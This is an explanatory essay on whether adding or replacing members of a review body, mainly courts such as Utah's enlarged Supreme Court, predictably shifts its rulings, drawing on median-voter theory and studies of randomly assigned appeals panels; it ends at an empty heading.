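# Whether changing the membership of a review body predictably changes its rulings

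## What counts as a predictable change in rulings

A review body is a group with the power to approve, reject or judge what others do or make. Courts are the most familiar kind, but regulatory commissions, audit panels and boards that oversee AI systems do similar work. The appointer is the person or institution that chooses the members, such as a president, a legislature or a company's directors. An appointer who dislikes a body's rulings can try to change its membership. Lawyers, political scientists and economists have long argued over how well anyone can predict the rulings that follow, and most of their evidence comes from courts.

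Utah is a recent example. The Republican supermajority in the state's Legislature lost several prominent cases, including those over congressional districts and a near-total abortion ban, and in late 2025 it passed a resolution condemning the redistricting decisions. Early in 2026, lawmakers added two seats to the Utah Supreme Court. According to KUER's *Utah Supreme Court enters new era after resignation, expansion and political battles* (2026), the chief justice publicly opposed the change, and a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice called it "a form of court packing". One justice had retired the year before and another resigned in May, so more than half of the enlarged court would be new. Gehrke reported in *The Republican overhaul of Utah's Supreme Court is complete* (2026) that the state Senate almost unanimously confirmed the governor's last two nominees on 16 September.

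### What "packing" covers

Enlargement means adding seats to a review body, and replacement means filling a seat after a member leaves or loses it. Utah did both within a year. Packing means changing a body's membership, usually by enlargement, to change its rulings, but scholars disagree about how broadly the term applies.

In *Court-Packing Plans*, the historian Leuchtenburg called the phrase "court-packing" ambiguous and noted that people use it more often as an insult than as a term of analysis. It has meant both filling natural vacancies and creating new seats to fill. In 2013, as Levy recounts in *Packing and Unpacking State Courts*, Republican senators accused President Obama of packing a federal appeals court when he nominated three judges to vacant seats. Obama answered that he was not adding seats. Levy uses the term only for a change in a court's size meant to affect its ideological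 make-up.

Kosař and Šipulová (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, define court-packing as any change in the composition of an existing court that is irregular, actively driven, and creates a new majority or restricts the old one. "Irregular" means contrary to existing constitutional norms. Forced retirements and stalled appointments can therefore qualify, as can added seats. President Trump's appointment of Brett Kavanaugh to the US Supreme Court does not qualify, although Kavanaugh replaced a swing justice, because Anthony Kennedy had resigned and the Constitution lets the president choose a successor.

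Experts disagree about how to classify individual episodes. Braver (2020) counts Congress's restoration of the US Supreme Court to nine seats in 1869 as the only successful packing in that court's history, but Leuchtenburg reported a scholarly consensus that the change had no partisan or ideological motive. A reviewer at SCOTUSblog objected that Braver had left out 2016, when the Senate kept the court one seat short for more than a year by refusing to confirm any nominee.

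Under Kosař and Šipulová's definition of court-packing, the new judges' later behaviour is irrelevant. A leader who adds seats to secure a loyal majority has packed the court even if the judges then rule independently. Showing that packing delivers the rulings the leader wanted therefore requires evidence beyond the fact that the court was packed.

### Votes, outcomes and reasons

New members can change the votes (how each member decides), the outcome (who wins the case) or the reasons (the rule that the ruling lays down) without changing the others. Suppose a court of seven has been splitting five to two, and a newcomer who sides with the two dissenters replaces one of the five. The split becomes four to three, but the same side still wins. The outcome flips only if the new median member, the one with equally many colleagues on either side, votes differently from the old one.

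On 20 February 2026, when the enlargement of Utah's Supreme Court was already law but the new seats were still empty, three justices dismissed the Legislature's appeal in the redistricting case. The dismissal left in place a map that gives Democrats a high chance of winning one of the state's four US House seats, according to the Associated Press' *Utah's Supreme Court rejects appeal to overturn congressional map with Democratic-leaning district* (2026). KUER's *Utah Supreme Court dismisses lawmakers' appeal to stop the new congressional map* (2026) reports that the justices held they lacked jurisdiction because lawmakers had appealed by an improper route before any final judgment, and that they did not decide whether the ruling against the old map was correct. A forecaster who simply counted the case as a loss for the Legislature would learn almost nothing about how the same three justices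 would rule on the substance.

### What a forecast must get right

A prediction about a changed body has four parts: direction (which side will win more often), size (how much more often), timing (when the shift will begin) and durability (how long it will last). A prediction that gets only the direction right may still be bad advice for the appointer. In Utah, any lawmakers who expected their new seats to help with the map for the 2026 elections would have been wrong on timing alone, because the sitting justices disposed of the appeal months before the new justices arrived.

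The forecast must also rest on facts that were public before the change, or it is hindsight. Higgins (2026), in *As Utah Supreme Court grows, Cox picks Bell and Menssen stress originalism*, described what Utahns knew in August about the last two nominees. Matthew Bell was a district judge and Michael Menssen a lawyer in private practice, and both stressed limits on judicial power and originalism, the view that a constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. The day before the Senate voted, the Salt Lake Tribune ran a headline to the effect that the nominees would be neither the Legislature's lapdog nor bound by past rulings. These facts support a guess at the direction of rulings in some kinds of case, but very little else.

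A more telling fact came out too late, after Menssen had joined the court. KSL's *Utah Supreme Court justice who signed Proposition 4 repeal petition will stay* describes how, as a private citizen, he had signed a petition to repeal the voter initiative against gerrymandering that underlies the redistricting suit. KSL reported the signature in October, and in December the court refused to disqualify him. Even this fact bears only loosely on the next ruling, because the dispute then before the justices concerned a new law that sends certain constitutional cases to panels of three judges. The court had heard argument on that law in October but had not ruled by 4 December.

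A useful forecast has to be more accurate than assuming that past win rates will continue, because most review bodies lean heavily one way whoever sits on them. Howell (2026) notes in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* that American appeals courts affirm the decision below in the vast majority of cases, so a forecaster who always predicts "affirmed" will usually be right without predicting anything about the effect of membership. Argentina's Supreme Court similarly upheld about 71 percent of the national laws and decrees whose constitutionality it ruled on in important cases between 1935 and 1997, a period that included coups, purges and enlargements.

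Sometimes it is hard to predict rulings better than by assuming they will stay the same. Howell assembled more than 700,000 published opinions from 24 state intermediate appeals courts and tested whether reversal rates changed after legislatures enlarged those courts. He found no statistically significant effect. His estimates are imprecise, and he studied court capacity, not attempts at packing, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when an appointer picks members for their views. It does suggest that extra seats alone are no reason to expect different rulings.

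### Three accounts of why members rule as they do

What to expect from new members depends on why members vote as they do. Scholars of courts usually debate three accounts, which Segal and Spaeth (2012), in *Models of Decision Making*, call the attitudinal, legal and rational choice models. The last is commonly known as the strategic account.

On the attitudinal account, members vote for the results they favour as policy. Each has an ideal point, the position that member most prefers on a line such as left to right, and votes for whichever option is closer to it. When a member is replaced, the vote in that seat moves by roughly the distance between the old ideal point and the new one. The shift should begin as soon as the new member sits and last unless that member's views change over the years. This account is the most encouraging for an appointer, who only has to find out what candidates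 think. *Making the Supreme Court*, a study of US nominations from 1930 to 2020, firmly supports it, concluding that new kinds of justices made new courts, which enacted new policies "in a predictable and understandable way". The claim may hold better for which side wins than for the reasons given. In a symposium on the model in the newsletter Law and Courts, the title of James Spriggs's contribution called it an explanation of case dispositions and "not substantive policy outcomes".

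*Judicial Decision Making* (2005), an encyclopedia entry, summarises the legal account as the view that members apply legal principles to the facts without regard to their own policy preferences. If that is right, replacing one competent lawyer with another should change little wherever text and precedent are clear, and an appointer who expects favours will be disappointed.

Regier, in *Two Views of the Legal Cathedral*, objects that political scientists have tended to refute an idealised version of this account, in which judges follow rigid rules that always yield one answer. This matters for forecasting because lawyers disagree in good faith about how to read a constitution and how much weight an old decision deserves, and an appointer can choose judges by their views on these questions. A court that gains two originalists may rule differently even if none of its judges votes on policy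 preferences. But the change will then follow from the judges' method of interpretation, which will sometimes lead to a ruling the appointer hates.

On the strategic account, members anticipate how others could punish or reward them. Helmke (2002), in *The Logic of Strategic Defection*, modeled this for Argentina, where the constitution guaranteed justices life tenure but incoming governments routinely removed them anyway. In her model, the current government picks the justices, who then rule for or against it. The government survives or falls by chance, and whoever then holds power decides whether to punish the court. Justices who want to keep their seats should therefore side with a government that looks secure and turn against one that looks likely to lose power, even if it appointed them. They should do so especially in cases the next government cares about.

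Helmke tested this on 7,562 votes from 1976 to 1995. Under President Raúl Alfonsín, who had named an entirely new court in 1983, justices voted against the government about 37 percent of the time up to 1987. In 1988 and 1989, with inflation out of control and his party losing ground, they did so an average of 47 percent of the time. In cases about presidential decrees, the share rose from 25 percent in 1987 to 67 percent in 1989, though it had also spiked in 1986, which the theory does not explain. The prediction fit less well in cases the government itself had appealed, where the share of votes against the government dropped in 1988 before rising again.

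The strategic account is the awkward one for an appointer because it implies that a member's loyalty lasts about as long as the appointer's power. How long a change in rulings lasts would then depend more on the next election than on the choice of member. The account also implies that rulings can change without any change in membership. Ho and Quinn (2009), in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, found that Justice Owen Roberts of the US Supreme Court shifted sharply and temporarily to the left in the 1936 term, when Franklin Roosevelt proposed to enlarge the court. Scholars still dispute whether the plan contributed to the shift.

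### Why before-and-after comparison misleads

If rulings change after new members arrive, the new members may not be the cause. Governments change courts when they are strong enough to do so, and that strength may affect rulings even without new members.

*Judicial Independence in Unstable Environments, Argentina 1935–1998* (Iaryczower, Spiller and Tommasi, 2002) shows why the effect of new members is hard to separate from the effect of the majority that lets a president appoint them. Until 1994 an Argentine president who controlled Congress could enlarge the Supreme Court by ordinary law. In the paper's model, a justice who opposes the president and holds the deciding vote will strike down a law if Congress is divided, because no punishment can follow, but will uphold it if the president controls Congress. The majority that makes enlargement possible therefore also makes sitting justices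 more compliant before anyone new joins. As the model predicts, justices were less likely to vote against the government when the president had firmer control of Congress. They were also more likely to vote against a president the less politically aligned they were with him, so membership does matter. But Iaryczower, Spiller and Tommasi had no direct measure of the justices' views, so they inferred alignment from who had appointed each justice.

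The enlargement of 1990 shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. President Carlos Menem raised the court from five seats to nine and, after two resignations, named six of the nine justices. By Helmke's count, votes against the government ran at 47 percent in Alfonsín's last two years and about 25 percent in the last two years of Menem's first term. The new seats do not explain the whole fall of some 22 percentage points, because the 47 percent came from justices deserting a collapsing government. The figure had been nearer 37 percent in that government's healthier years. Even after Menem had his own majority, justices at first voted against him about as often as they had against earlier governments in their early years. Votes against him then rose to 40 percent in 1993 and fell only afterwards, when his economic policies were succeeding and he was heading for re-election.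 Helmke grants that in those final years it is hard to tell whether justices sincerely agreed with the government or were being prudent.

Elections also make the effect of a membership change harder to isolate. Bredemeier, Foell and Hartmann (2025), who study the economic effects of the US Supreme Court's ideology, point out that economic conditions help decide who wins the presidency and the Senate, and therefore who joins the court. Case selection is another complication, because litigants who expect a hostile bench settle or stay away, while those who expect a friendly one bring bolder claims. The win rates before and after a change therefore cover different sets of disputes.

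If strong governments pack courts and then win, an appointer could fairly call the wins predictable, whatever caused them. But that does not help a government decide whether packing is worth the trouble, since the same government might have won just as often with the old members.

The remedy is to find cases in which something other than politics decides who sits. Mehmood (2021), in *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges*, found one in Pakistan, which in 2010 moved the choice of High Court judges from the president to a commission of judges. The state won about half its cases before the reform and about 40 percent afterwards, but the country had also gone from military to democratic rule in 2008, so the reform may not have caused the drop. Judges there must retire at 62. Some benches happened to have judges reaching that age in 2010 and received the commission's appointees at once,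 while others had to wait. Comparing these benches, Mehmood estimated that a 10 percent rise in judges chosen by the commission cut the state's wins by about 2 percentage points. Retirements in the three years before the reform, when the president still filled vacancies, made no difference. The effect appeared in disputes over land and human rights but not in ordinary criminal cases.

In a natural experiment, chance or an outside event settles who decides. Courts that assign judges by lot create such experiments, which let researchers compare different judges under the same government. Hubert and Copus estimate that the effect of drawing a Republican appointee in US civil rights cases was 1.0 percentage point for suits filed under President Clinton and 7.4 for those filed under President Obama. Researchers can also use appointees' voting records to compare what observers expected at the time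 of appointment with how the member later voted. Enlargements and takeovers across many countries provide cases with weak appointers as well as strong ones, and regulatory commissions change members often enough to show a pattern. In the cleanest designs, researchers assign or exchange the reviewers. But lotteries and experiments both hold the surrounding politics constant, so they miss whatever an appointer gains by frightening the members who stay.

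## What voting theory predicts when members are added or replaced

If members vote for whatever lies closest to their own views, as the attitudinal account holds, then a body's rulings depend on how those views are distributed. Voting theory uses each member's preferred position, called an ideal point, to predict whose position decides and how far the deciding position can move when someone joins or leaves. Some results suggest that an appointer with only one seat to fill may be unable to shift rulings as far as they want.

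### Why the median member decides

In a simple example, nine judges sit on a line from 10 (most liberal) to 90 (most conservative), ten points apart, so the median judge is at 50. A case offers two possible rulings, one at 30 and one at 60. Each judge votes for the nearer ruling, so the dividing point is halfway between the rulings, at 45. The four judges from 10 to 40 vote for the ruling at 30, and the five from 50 to 90 vote for the ruling at 60. The median judge would be on the winning side whether the dividing point fell to her left or her right, because she would vote with all four judges on the other side of her, giving them at least five votes.

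The same reasoning applies when the judges can choose any position on the line. A ruling at 50 beats a rival at 60 because the median member and everyone to her left prefer it, and it beats a rival at 40 because the median member and everyone to her right prefer it. Political economists call this the median voter theorem. *Making the Supreme Court* describes the version that scholars apply to courts, in which the median justice decides which side wins and also controls the content of the majority opinion. In this version, the other justices matter only because their positions determine who the median is.

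The theorem requires that all views fit on one line, that the majority rules and that members vote for the option closer to their own view. Real courts meet these conditions only roughly. Votes in tax cases, for instance, follow a left-right order only loosely. The US Supreme Court also decides many cases unanimously, and replacing one justice cannot change who wins a case that would otherwise be decided nine to zero. The two standard statistical methods for estimating justices' ideal points discard unanimous cases because they cannot show which justices are more liberal than others. Forecasts based on these estimates therefore apply to contested cases and may exaggerate how far apart a court's members are.

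### Replacing one member of nine

Cameron and Kastellec (2016), in *Are Supreme Court Nominations a Move-the-Median Game?*, describe how replacing one justice can change the Court's median. If the nine justices are numbered from most liberal to most conservative, the fifth is the median. When one leaves, the new median depends on where the replacement falls relative to the middle two of the remaining eight.

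Suppose one of the four most liberal members leaves. The middle two of the remaining eight are the old fifth and sixth, counting from the most liberal. If the newcomer is more liberal than the old fifth, the old fifth is still the median. If the newcomer is more conservative than the old sixth, the old sixth becomes the median. A newcomer who falls between the two becomes the median. The table gives the new median for every case.

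| Who leaves | Newcomer is left of the middle two | Newcomer is between them | Newcomer is right of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old first to fourth | Old fifth | Newcomer | Old sixth |
| Old fifth | Old fourth | Newcomer | Old sixth |
| Old sixth to ninth | Old fourth | Newcomer | Old fifth |

The new median can therefore only be the old fourth, fifth or sixth member, or the newcomer if she falls between the old fourth and sixth. On the evenly spaced court above, one appointment cannot move the median below 40 or above 60. If a president replaces the judge at 10 with one at 95, the seat moves by 85 points but the median moves by only 10.

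It also follows that many different newcomers have the same effect. If the judge at 80 leaves, the median stays at 50 whether the newcomer sits at 50, 70 or 99. Cameron and Kastellec call such nominees median-equivalent. A conservative president can please his supporters by choosing the candidate at 99, but for now the same side wins each case. The choice may matter later if other members leave. The president can pull the median towards himself only if the median member or someone more liberal leaves. When an appointer has to wait for vacancies, his effect on rulings may therefore depend more on which member leaves than on whom he picks.

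Two recent vacancies on the US Supreme Court show the difference. When the conservative Antonin Scalia died in 2016, President Obama could have moved the median far to the left by replacing him with Merrick Garland. The Senate refused to act on Garland, and President Trump then filled the seat with Neil Gorsuch, which returned the median to a solidly conservative position. In 2020 Amy Coney Barrett replaced the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg, so a seat moved from the left of the median to the right. Brett Kavanaugh became the median justice, and by the estimates in *Making the Supreme Court*, which begin in 1950, he was the most conservative median to that point.

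### Adding seats

Enlarging a body raises the limit on how far its median can move. Suppose an appointer adds an even number of members, k, to a court of nine, and all of them are more conservative than every current member. The enlarged court has 9 + k members, so its median is the member in place 5 + k/2, counting from the liberal end. The old members keep their places in this count because every newcomer is more conservative than they are. The decisive vote therefore moves to the old sixth member after two additions, the old seventh after four, and the old eighth after six. Adding k such members to any body with an odd number of members likewise moves the median k/2 places along the old order, until the newcomers outnumber the old members. After that, the median is one of the newcomers.

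The new members do not have to be extreme to shift the median. On the evenly spaced court, adding four members at 75 moves the median to 70, and so does adding four at 99, because in both cases all four are above the old seventh member.

Adding a seat moves the median half a place. Replacing a member on the far side of the median from the appointer with one on the near side moves it a whole place, because the appointer gains a vote and the opposing side loses one. In Utah, adding two seats to a court of five could by itself have moved the median only one place. But two justices also left, so four of the seven seats had new occupants. If all four newcomers stood to one side of the three remaining justices, the median would be one of the newcomers.

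Adding one seat to a nine-member court makes a court of ten, which can tie. At best, the appointer turns a five-to-four defeat into a five-to-five tie, and on many courts a tie leaves the lower court's ruling in force.

Moving the median several places may still change very little if the members in those places are close together. If the nine members sit at 10, 20, 30, 48, 50, 51, 52, 80 and 90, four conservative additions make the old seventh member the median, a move from 50 to 52. Only cases whose dividing point falls between those two positions come out differently. On the evenly spaced court, the same four additions would have moved the median by 20 points. But if five members sit between 10 and 30 and the other four between 70 and 90, just two conservative additions move the median from the lower group to the upper one, a shift of at least 40 points.

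The US Supreme Court of the 2000s and 2010s looked more like this last court. *Making the Supreme Court* found two separate blocs with few justices, and sometimes none, between them. To predict what extra seats would achieve, an appointer has to know how far apart the sitting members' positions are as well as how many members are on each side.

### When the appointer cannot be sure of the newcomers

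In practice an appointer can only estimate how a candidate will vote, whereas the discussion so far has treated newcomers' positions as known. Suppose a court of nine has ruled five to four against the appointer, who then adds seats and brings the same question back. The sitting members vote as before, and each newcomer independently has probability p of voting the way the appointer wants.

The appointer already has four votes. With k new seats, a majority is 5 + k/2, so he needs the votes of k/2 + 1 new members, which means both of two, three of four, or four of six. With four new seats, the chance of reversing the ruling is the chance that all four new members vote as he hopes plus the chance that exactly three do, or p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p).

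| New seats | Newcomers' votes needed | Chance of reversal if p = 0.9 | Chance of reversal if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 65% |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 74% |

With two new seats and newcomers who are each 70 percent reliable, the appointer is slightly more likely to lose again than to win. Adding more seats means he can win even if one newcomer defects, which helps more when he is less sure of his candidates. Going from four new seats to six raises his chance of winning by more than nine percentage points if each newcomer is 70 percent reliable, compared with less than four points if each is 90 percent reliable.

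Filling a vacancy can help the appointer more than adding two seats, depending on who leaves. If one of the five hostile members leaves, the appointer needs only the replacement's vote, so his chance of winning is p, either 90 or 70 percent. If one of his four supporters leaves, he can at best replace the lost vote.

The starting margin matters too. Adding two seats cannot reverse a six-to-three ruling. Adding four would reverse it only if every newcomer voted as hoped, which has a 66 percent chance at p = 0.9 and a 24 percent chance at p = 0.7. Adding six would reverse it even if one newcomer voted the other way, which raises the chances to 89 and 42 percent.

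All these figures depend on the newcomers voting independently, which is hard to believe when the same appointer chose them for the same reasons. If he picks only originalists and the constitution's original meaning happens to favor the other side, he may lose all their votes at once. If the newcomers always vote alike, the chance of reversal is p however many seats he adds. With two seats, this raises his chances from 81 to 90 percent if p is 0.9, and from 49 to 70 percent if p is 0.7, because he needs both votes and the newcomers never split. With six seats, it lowers his chances from 98 to 90 percent or from 74 to 70 percent, because the extra seats no longer make up for defectors. If the newcomers voted as a bloc in half of all cases and independently in the rest, six seats at p = 0.9 would give him a chance of about 94 percent.

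The value of p comes from how reliably appointees have voted in the past, but the appointer can also raise it by choosing candidates further from the centre. Cameron and Kastellec describe a model by Bailey and Spitzer (2015) in which presidents cannot be certain of a nominee's views and so have reason to nominate very extreme people. Suppose the judge at 10 has left the evenly spaced court, and a conservative president wants to move the median from 50 to 60. If a nominee who seems to be at 65 turns out to be 20 points more liberal, he lands at 45 and the median stays at 50. If a nominee who seems to be at 90 turns out to be 20 points more liberal, he lands at 70 and the median still moves to 60. When the president is right about their views, either nominee moves the median to 60, so the more extreme choice protects him against a mistake without changing who wins cases.

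### Tests on the US Supreme Court

Political scientists have combined the median argument with a theory of how presidents and senators choose justices. In these move-the-median models, the president tries to bring the median justice as close as possible to his own position, and the Senate rejects any nominee who would move the median justice further from the median senator. Suppose that, on a left-right scale, the president is at 80, the median senator at 30 and the median justice at 50, and a justice at 10 leaves. The Senate would reject any nominee to the right of 50, so the best the president can do is nominate someone at 50 and leave the median where it is.

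Cameron and Kastellec wrote the senator's decision in a form that covers all the main versions of the theory. Let s be the senator's ideal point, n the nominee's, and m and m′ the old and new medians of the court. The senator votes to confirm if

λ|s − m′| + (1 − λ)|s − n| ≤ |s − m|.

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the senator cares only about where the court's median ends up, and at λ = 0 only about the nominee's own views, perhaps because voters will judge her by them.

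In *Supreme Court Appointments as a Move‐the‐Median Game*, Krehbiel (2007) modelled the conditions under which an appointment immediately affects policy, and tested the predictions on about four decades of appointments to the court. The data strongly supported the two predictions that set his model apart from earlier ones, but only weakly supported a further prediction that justices time their retirements strategically.

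Cameron and Kastellec then examined all 46 nominations from 1937 to 2010 and found very little support for the theory's account of who gets nominated and confirmed. They placed presidents, senators, justices and nominees on a common scale, once using a measure built on congressional roll-call votes and once using positions that politicians had taken on Supreme Court decisions. They estimated nominees' views from newspaper editorials written at the time of the nomination, which the nominees' later votes on the court could not have influenced. They repeated the tests on 1,000 simulated sets of positions to allow for measurement error.

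The version in which senators care only about the court's median predicted 68 percent of individual roll-call votes correctly. Predicting "yes" every time would have been more accurate, since senators voted yes about 87 percent of the time. When this version predicted a no vote, senators were still three times as likely to vote yes as no. In roughly a third of nominations, the Senate confirmed someone whom every version of the theory predicted it would reject.

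Presidents did not behave as predicted either. On the same measure, 20 of the 46 nominees stood to move the court's median further from the median senator, and the Senate confirmed 16 of them. In 21 nominations, the president could in theory do no better than to nominate someone at the old median, but only four of those nominees had estimated positions statistically indistinguishable from it. Most of the other 17 were on the president's side of the old median.

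A few presidents erred the other way and picked nominees on the opposite side of the old median from themselves. Cameron and Kastellec call these choices "own goals" and found eight clear cases on the roll-call measure, all under Roosevelt, Truman and Eisenhower. On the other measure, which starts only in 1951, none was statistically significant. These presidents often had aims besides policy. Truman nominated Harold Burton, a good friend, because he was a Republican. Eisenhower chose William Brennan partly to restore a Catholic seat on the court before an election. Such cases are weak evidence of how well a president who cares mainly about rulings can foresee them.

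Measurement error could in principle have produced these results, but Cameron and Kastellec argue in their online appendix that it probably did not. Similar measures of the distance between senator and nominee predict confirmation votes well, and the theory's wrong predictions run in a consistent direction. They found that senators were more likely to vote yes when the theory predicted a no if the nominee was well qualified or came from their own party's president. Wrong predictions have also become less common in recent decades, as confirmation fights have grown more ideological. Cameron and Kastellec (2017) later published an erratum because the article had wrongly described some nominees as moving the median under two versions of the theory. The error did not affect the empirical tests.

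These findings do not count against the median argument as an account of how courts vote, because Cameron and Kastellec tested whom presidents choose and whom senators accept, not whether rulings follow the median once a justice has joined. If the Senate confirms nominees it should have blocked under the selection theory, the median moves further towards the president than that theory allows. This is encouraging for an appointer, since the Senate has often failed to block such nominees.

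Anderson, Cottrell and Shipan studied changes on the court itself in a 2015 working paper, *Can the President Move the Supreme Court?* Its main finding, according to Cameron and Kastellec, was that the median justice moved in the president's direction even after nominations in which the Senate should have prevented it. Anderson, Cottrell and Shipan also published *The Power to Appoint* in 2019, which *Making the Supreme Court* cites, along with Krehbiel's article, as evidence that a change in the median changes how the court as a whole votes.

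This evidence better supports a forecast of the direction of change than of its size. Anderson, Cottrell and Shipan inferred the median's position from the justices' votes, so their result describes how voting changed after an appointment. An appointer choosing a nominee does not have those votes yet and has to rely on something like the editorials, which are a rougher guide.

### Who shapes the reasons

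Judges who vote for the winning side still have to agree on an opinion, and the court's median member may not control what it says. Carrubba, Friedman, Martin and Vanberg (2012) proposed that opinions reflect the views of the median member of the majority, not of the whole court. They reasoned that justices care who wins the case and can write separately if they dislike the opinion, which weakens the court median's bargaining position.

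If the median member of the majority determines the rule, an appointment can change the law without changing which side wins any case. On the evenly spaced court, when the five members from 50 to 90 form the majority, their median is at 70. If a judge at 85 replaces the one at 60, the court's median stays at 50 and the same side still wins five to four. But the majority now consists of the members at 50, 70, 80, 85 and 90, so its median moves to 80 and the winning side gets a broader rule.

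Cameron, Park and Beim (2009), in *Shaping Supreme Court Policy Through Appointments*, tested rival theories of opinion content using Sandra Day O'Connor's replacement of Potter Stewart in 1981. They chose it because the court's membership had been stable for long periods before and after, which gave them many opinions to compare. If the median justice controlled every opinion, O'Connor's arrival should have shifted all the continuing justices' opinions by the same amount, but if each opinion's author wrote what they preferred, those opinions should not have changed.

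Justice O'Connor's majority opinions were more conservative than those of Justice Stewart, whom she replaced, and neither justice's opinions stood at the court's median. After she joined, the conservatives and most of the moderates wrote more conservative majority opinions, while some liberals wrote somewhat more liberal ones. Cameron, Park and Beim called the findings "quite harsh" to the median model and thought they fitted better with theories that give an opinion's author some influence but not full control. They concluded that presidents have substantial opportunities to shape policy through appointments. This is only one case, though, and an appointer could hardly have predicted which colleagues would move towards the newcomer and which away.

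### Which cases the body hears

Cameron, Park and Beim also set aside the possibility that the court took different cases with O'Connor than it had with Stewart. A change of membership can change which cases the court takes. The US Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, and four of the nine justices must vote to hear one. If the justices are ordered from most liberal to most conservative, the liberal side needs the fourth justice to reach four votes, and the conservative side needs the sixth. Political scientists call these two justices hearing pivots, because their votes decide whether a case is heard.

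In Sasso and Judd's model, presented in *Case Selection and Supreme Court Pivots*, majorities shrink and rulings become more polarised when the hearing pivots become more extreme. When the median becomes more extreme but the hearing pivots stay the same, rulings also become more extreme, though the range of cases the court hears changes less. Replacing a justice who is neither the median nor a hearing pivot can also matter. If an extreme justice is replaced by someone even more extreme, the court's likely ruling can move away from a hearing pivot whose vote is needed to take the case. That pivot may then prefer the existing precedent and vote not to hear the case. A president who appoints a more extreme justice may therefore get fewer rulings on the questions he cares about.

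Even when a body must hear every case brought to it, settlements can completely hide the effect of a change in its membership. Suppose a court's median moves from 50 to 70, and both sides in every dispute know it. The disputes that reach judgment used to cluster around 50 and now cluster around 70. If each side wins about half of these close cases both before and after the move, a count of wins will show no effect. Yet conservatives now win every dispute between 50 and 70 that they would once have lost, mostly through settlements that no one records as rulings.

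## Evidence from judges assigned to cases by lot

The US federal courts of appeals, which sit between the trial courts and the Supreme Court, decide tens of thousands of cases a year. A panel of three judges decides nearly every case, and each court chooses the three from a larger bench by something close to a lottery. Panels with different memberships therefore hear similar cases in the same court and year. If panels with more Democratic appointees rule differently on average, neither the cases nor the political climate can explain the difference.

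In 2007, a Fourth Circuit panel held by two votes to one that the Bush administration had no power to detain a lawful US resident indefinitely as a suspected enemy combatant. President Clinton had appointed the two judges in the majority, and President George W. Bush had appointed the dissenter. Kastellec (2011), in *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time*, points out that the circuit's judges were then evenly split between the parties, so a different draw might well have produced a ruling for the government. Two months later, the full circuit voted to vacate the ruling and rehear the case.

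### The pattern across all appeals

In *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, Cohen (2025) examined about 640,000 decisions of all kinds from 1985 to 2020, whereas earlier researchers studied a few thousand published rulings on contested subjects such as abortion. She classified each judge by the appointing president's party. The number of Democratic appointees on a panel was associated with the result in categories that together make up about 90 percent of cases.

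Cohen found that panels with more Democratic appointees sided more often with the party that looked weaker, such as a prisoner suing prison officials. She calls this a "pro-weak" tendency. When the two sides looked equal, these panels were more willing to overturn the lower court, which she calls "less deference".

The estimate of the first tendency's size comes from Cohen (2024), an earlier version of the paper with the same title, which covers about 670,000 decisions. She counted a ruling as pro-weak if the panel changed or sent back a decision that the weaker party had appealed, or left in place a decision that the stronger party had appealed. She compared panels within the same circuit and year, adjusting for the type of appeal, the trial district, and the judges' sex, race and experience. The table shows the weaker party's chance of success. The figures for all-Democratic panels are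 approximate because they are calculated from her baselines and percentage increases.

| Type of case | Cases | Three Republican appointees | Three Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal appeals | 199,000 | 10% | 15% |
| Prisoners against officials | 125,000 | 12% | 18% |
| Immigrants against the government | 57,000 | 7% | 19% |
| Individuals against institutions | 102,000 | 23% | 33% |
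| Private parties against the US | 56,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Petitions filed directly with the appeals court | 12,000 | 7% | 10% |
| All six types | 553,000 | 13% | 20% |

Cohen describes the overall difference of seven extra wins in every hundred cases as a 53 percent increase in the "odds" of a pro-weak ruling, which makes it sound larger. She uses "odds" to mean the chance of winning, while statisticians usually mean the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For litigants who usually lose, the definition makes little difference: a 53 percent increase takes a 13 percent chance to about 20 percent on Cohen's definition and about 19 percent on the usual one. The gap is much larger for someone with an even chance, whose chance would rise to about 77 percent on Cohen's definition and about 60 percent on the usual one.

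Because weaker parties bring most appeals, the pattern could arise if Democratic appointees reversed more decisions in general. To check, Cohen looked separately at appeals by the stronger party. In criminal cases and in suits between individuals and institutions, panels with more Democratic appointees reversed less often when the stronger side had appealed, so a general tendency to reverse cannot be the whole explanation. In suits between private parties and the federal government, the panel's make-up made no significant difference to how often the stronger side's appeals led to reversal.

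In about 80,000 civil cases between two individuals or two institutions, Democratic appointees appeared generally more willing to reverse than Republican appointees. Cohen suggests that Democratic appointees may care more about correcting errors in individual cases, while Republican appointees may care more about the time and money saved by deferring to the lower court, but her data cannot confirm these motives.

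Even among unanimous decisions, which made up about 97 percent of Cohen's data, the results varied with the number of Democratic appointees. This weakens an argument from judges who have long denied that party matters in most appeals. Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, both former chief judges of the appeals court in Washington, D.C., pointed out that panels almost always agree, and Edwards argued that this shows judges of both parties read the law the same way. But three judges can agree on a result that three others would have unanimously rejected, so a low rate of dissent is poor evidence that changing a body's members would not change its rulings.

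The pattern was also proportionally about as strong in civil cases on politically neutral subjects as in those on contested ones. In rulings the panel chose to publish, which set precedent, the weaker party's chance rose from 29 percent before three Republican appointees to about 42 percent before three Democratic ones. In unpublished rulings, it rose from 10 to about 15 percent.

### Subjects on which party did not predict votes

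Earlier research had suggested narrower effects. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested whether the appointing president's party predicted a judge's vote on contested subjects, and whether the judge's colleagues strengthened or weakened that tendency. Party and colleagues both mattered in many areas, including affirmative action, campaign finance, sex and disability discrimination, and environmental regulation.

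In criminal appeals, federalism cases and disputes over the taking of private property, Republican and Democratic appointees voted essentially alike. This evidence suggests that replacing one party's appointees with the other's would do little to change rulings on these subjects.

The null finding on criminal appeals conflicts with Cohen's finding, which is probably the better guide to the average. Cohen had nearly 200,000 criminal appeals. Sunstein and his colleagues had about 5,000 published cases across more than a dozen subjects, or a few hundred for a typical subject, and a sample that small can easily miss a difference of five percentage points. Cohen's six categories do not separate out federalism or takings cases, so her study does not test the other two null results.

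### How colleagues change a judge's vote

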